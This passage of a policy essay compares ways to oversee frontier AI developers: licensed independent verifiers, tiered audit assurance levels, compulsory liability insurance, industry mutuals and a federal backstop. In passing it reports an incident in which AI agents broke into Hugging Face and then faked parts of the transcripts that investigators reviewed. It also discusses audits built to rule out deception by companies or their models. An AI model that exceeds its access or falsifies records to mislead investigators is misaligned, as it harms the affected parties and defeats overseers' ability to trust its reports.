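The idea behind IVOs is older than these laws. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed it under the name "regulatory markets" and set it out in 2023 with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, governments would license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. According to Weil, Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

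The argument starts from the claim that governments understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date too quickly. This is broadly right, but the gap in understanding varies by country. The UK's AI Security Institute has found behaviour that OpenAI's own published tests did not reveal, while its American counterpart has a fraction of its funding.

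Supporters argue that a government can name the outcomes it wants and leave the testing to specialists. In a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of Fathom gave child safety, data privacy, controllability and interpretability as examples of such outcomes. Someone still has to decide how controllable a system must be, and if the independent verification organisations (IVOs) decide, they set the standard they are paid to apply. Mansbach acknowledged that testing is hard because a model's answers vary from run to run and a suggestion that is harmless to most people could be disastrous for a vulnerable person.

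Competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) is supposed to keep their tests current, since an IVO with better methods should win business. That works if customers want accuracy, but competition can also make testing more lenient, as it did when New York garages competing for inspection customers passed more cars.

Companies must also want the certificate. Mansbach expects them to seek it for clearer liability, easier access to insurance and an advantage with buyers. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese legal scholar on the same panel, doubted that executives would pay for verification without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments create that benefit by buying only verified systems.

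A bill in Congress would make verification compulsory instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. CSIS describes the discussion draft that preceded it, the Great American AI Act, in more detail:

- Developers of cutting-edge models with more than $500m in annual revenue would need an IVO within a year, and a new review every six months after that.
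- The IVO would see unredacted material and report any weakness in the developer's controls. It would judge whether the safety plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it.
- CAISI, the US government's evaluator, would license the IVOs and could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model.
- Violations would cost up to $1m each per day.

This draft covers the main gaps in the Illinois law. It would also give CAISI $100m a year, nearly seven times its 2026 budget. But CAISI would also need protection from political pressure, since the White House removed one of its directors after four days. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. CSIS thinks the Illinois rules might be among them.

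### The objection that developers hire their own referees

Weil argues that this model repeats the mistake that discredited the credit-rating agencies in 2008. Developers would typically choose and pay their IVO. An IVO that depends on repeat business has reason to be lenient, and developers can shop around for a lenient one.

In his view, a liability shield would make things worse. A developer that can be sued for any harm has reason to look for every affordable way to prevent it, but if a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer has reason to do only what it needs to do to get the certificate.

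The usual reply is that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil answers that spotting leniency requires a public body that can second-guess difficult technical judgments and withstand powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for IVOs. This is a strong point, but checking a sample of somebody else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. In Gujarat, for example, engineering colleges repeated only one reading in five.

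CSIS replies that independent verification organisations (IVOs) differ from rating agencies because they would work under a public licence and the Connecticut and Ohio schemes ban IVO staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify. Ohio's bill, still in committee in August, would give a verified company a presumption against liability but withdraw it if the company had misled its IVO.

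These rules address bribery and fraud more than the verifier's need to win its next contract. An IVO whose staff own no shares still loses income if its biggest client leaves. The threat of disqualification didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Their reporting improved under a package of changes in which someone else assigned and paid them, and somebody checked their work. None of the IVO schemes described here takes the choice of verifier away from the company.

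Supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on electrical goods and whose fees come from manufacturers. Weil responds that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down, and built its reputation while it answered to them. Weil adds that the manufacturers' customers value a strict test because they are usually the people a faulty toaster would hurt. The OpenAI test, by contrast, harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer.

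### How deep an audit should go

Readers can learn little from a licence about how thoroughly the verifier investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit.

Level 1 is the best of current practice and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives the auditor more confidence because the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines the risks of the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

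The top level is hard to reach because, to rule out deception, an auditor would need records that neither the company nor its models could have altered. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators read.

Depending on the level, the proposed access extends beyond queries to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality terms. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to read, though such summaries can be wrong, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

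Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit like Illinois's could be out of date within weeks if the developer releases a new model. They suggest combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the product.

To keep auditors independent of developers, they propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the two, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They discuss the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on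 that company.

The paper's insurance proposals are more modest. Governments would decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, and would require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Weil and Trout, who both contributed to the paper, would each go much further.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would have insurers do the verifying instead. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, so an insurer that misjudged a developer would pay for the mistake. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, or hire an IVO. It would also have reason to keep monitoring the developer after selling the policy, because its money would remain at risk all year.

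The government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it already knows how to do. It wouldn't need to judge whether a model is safe.

Critics say that nobody can price such a novel risk or keep up with a technology that changes every few months. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major event, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the price.

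He also expects insurers to charge more when they can't assess the risk well, which would reward developers for sharing information. Suppose an insurer charged 6% of the policy limit to a developer that shared its logs and 10% to one that didn't. Sharing the logs would save $12m a year on a $300m policy. That might not persuade a company with tens of billions in revenue, but the saving on a $2bn policy would be $80m.

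Cyber insurance suggests that insurers may not look closely at a risk just because they might have to pay for it. Weil accepts that having money at stake is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. He also accepts that insurance doesn't work for the worst catastrophes, because they would bankrupt the insurer too, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about them. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened.

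### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout agrees that insurance should be compulsory but thinks a badly designed law would achieve almost nothing. He compares two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
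| Policy limit | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Which insurers qualify | Any, including one owned by the developer | Only financially strong ones that the developer doesn't own |

Under the broad design, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they can and learn the right price only as claims come in. The richest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. A captive spreads no risk and brings in no outside judgment, so a developer that underestimates a danger would buy cover from a subsidiary that probably underestimates it too.

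A different problem with the narrow design is that there may be no insurer willing to sell the policy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few large ones might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500m. These estimates are informal, and no one has tested them by trying to buy such a policy.

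If the same rates applied to a $2bn policy, the premium would be $120m to $200m a year. The $500,000 review described earlier, which could cost more than the premium on a $50m policy, would cost less than 0.5% of this one. An insurer could afford a permanent team of specialists for each developer. This is the best argument for large limits, and it holds even if the insurer can't accurately predict the chance of disaster.

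Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to provide this cover by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers didn't, governments could threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool. He prefers the mutual because its members would share the benefit of preventing accidents, and because developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology.

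A mutual would be financially fragile at first, however. Five developers that each paid $120m to $200m would contribute $600m to $1bn in the first year, but a single full claim would be $2bn. The mutual would need reserves, or the right to demand more money from its members after a loss. It would also employ people on loan from the companies it inspects. Rival developers would have reason to watch one another, but they might also agree to keep inspections lenient for everyone. Public inspection reports would make such an agreement harder to carry out.

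Trout's employer could gain from a law that makes insurance compulsory. He acknowledges that successful private regulation could leave governments with less expertise of their own. That expertise would still be essential for catastrophes that cost more than $2bn.

### Who pays above the limit

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, a promise that the government will cover losses too large for private insurers. The backstop would follow the structure of the law on nuclear accidents. An industry group that includes AIUC has outlined a version in which private insurance would pay about the first $500m. A fund financed by the whole AI industry would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that.

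Having taxpayers cover the worst losses creates a risk of moral hazard. CSIS cites the industry group's warning that the US backstop for terrorism insurance has worked as a subsidy and seems to have encouraged carelessness. Using industry money before public money is meant to limit this risk.

The earlier example of a $100m precaution shows how far the approach could succeed. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $50bn harm by half a percentage point, which is worth $250m a year to society. Suppose the developer's own layer is $500m, and five developers share a $20bn industry fund equally.

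| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $4.5bn | $22.5m |
| Its four rivals | $16bn | $80m |
| The government | $29.5bn | $147.5m |

The developer alone would refuse to spend $100m on the precaution. The industry as a whole would save $102.5m, slightly more than the precaution costs, so it would want the precaution taken. But rivals could ensure this only if they could see that the precaution was missing and had the power to insist on it, so the fund needs inspectors and enforceable rules as well as money. With a $10bn fund, the industry would save only $52.5m, less than the cost, and would let the developer skip the precaution.

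CSIS would delay activating the backstop, because Congress can't set sensible thresholds without data on losses. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a private market to develop without federal help, in which case the backstop would never pay out. The law would also need to define an AI catastrophe precisely to avoid disputes over coverage. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4bn, and settled only in 2024.

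The first step in the CSIS plan is a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. A law would require them to report severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure. Giving firms a place to send reports would help with rare faults that no single deployer sees often enough to recognise.

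### Which designs have evidence behind them

No one has tested any of these schemes on frontier AI. Some of their parts have worked elsewhere, while others rest mostly on an analogy with an industry that became safer, possibly for other reasons.

| Part of the design | Evidence from elsewhere | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | A randomised experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package | None of the audit laws |
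| Verifiers compete for the companies they check | Competition made New York's garages more lenient | Connecticut, California and the federal bill |
| Compulsory insurance priced by risk | Fewer fuel-tank leaks in Michigan | The insurance mandates |
| One specialist insurer or shared fund | Safer nuclear plants, with no comparison group | The narrow mandate and the federal backstop |
| Confidential incident reports | Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands a year | The proposed incident database |

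The Michigan evidence supports a mandate for deployers better than one for frontier developers, because an insurer can recognise a missing backup about as easily as an old fuel tank. This weighs against Trout's proposal to leave deployers out. His design relies more on the nuclear precedent, where government inspectors also worked in the plants. The aviation scheme shows that people will report mistakes if it is safe to do so, but a company may not know that its AI system has made an error, whereas pilots notice a near miss.

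Connecticut's pilot could supply some of the missing evidence. Its law requires the University of Connecticut to evaluate the scheme and recommend whether to make it permanent. But companies that volunteer for verification are probably more careful than other companies, so a low failure rate among them would be weak evidence that the scheme works. The state could learn more if it assigned each volunteer to a random IVO and had another IVO repeat some of the checks.
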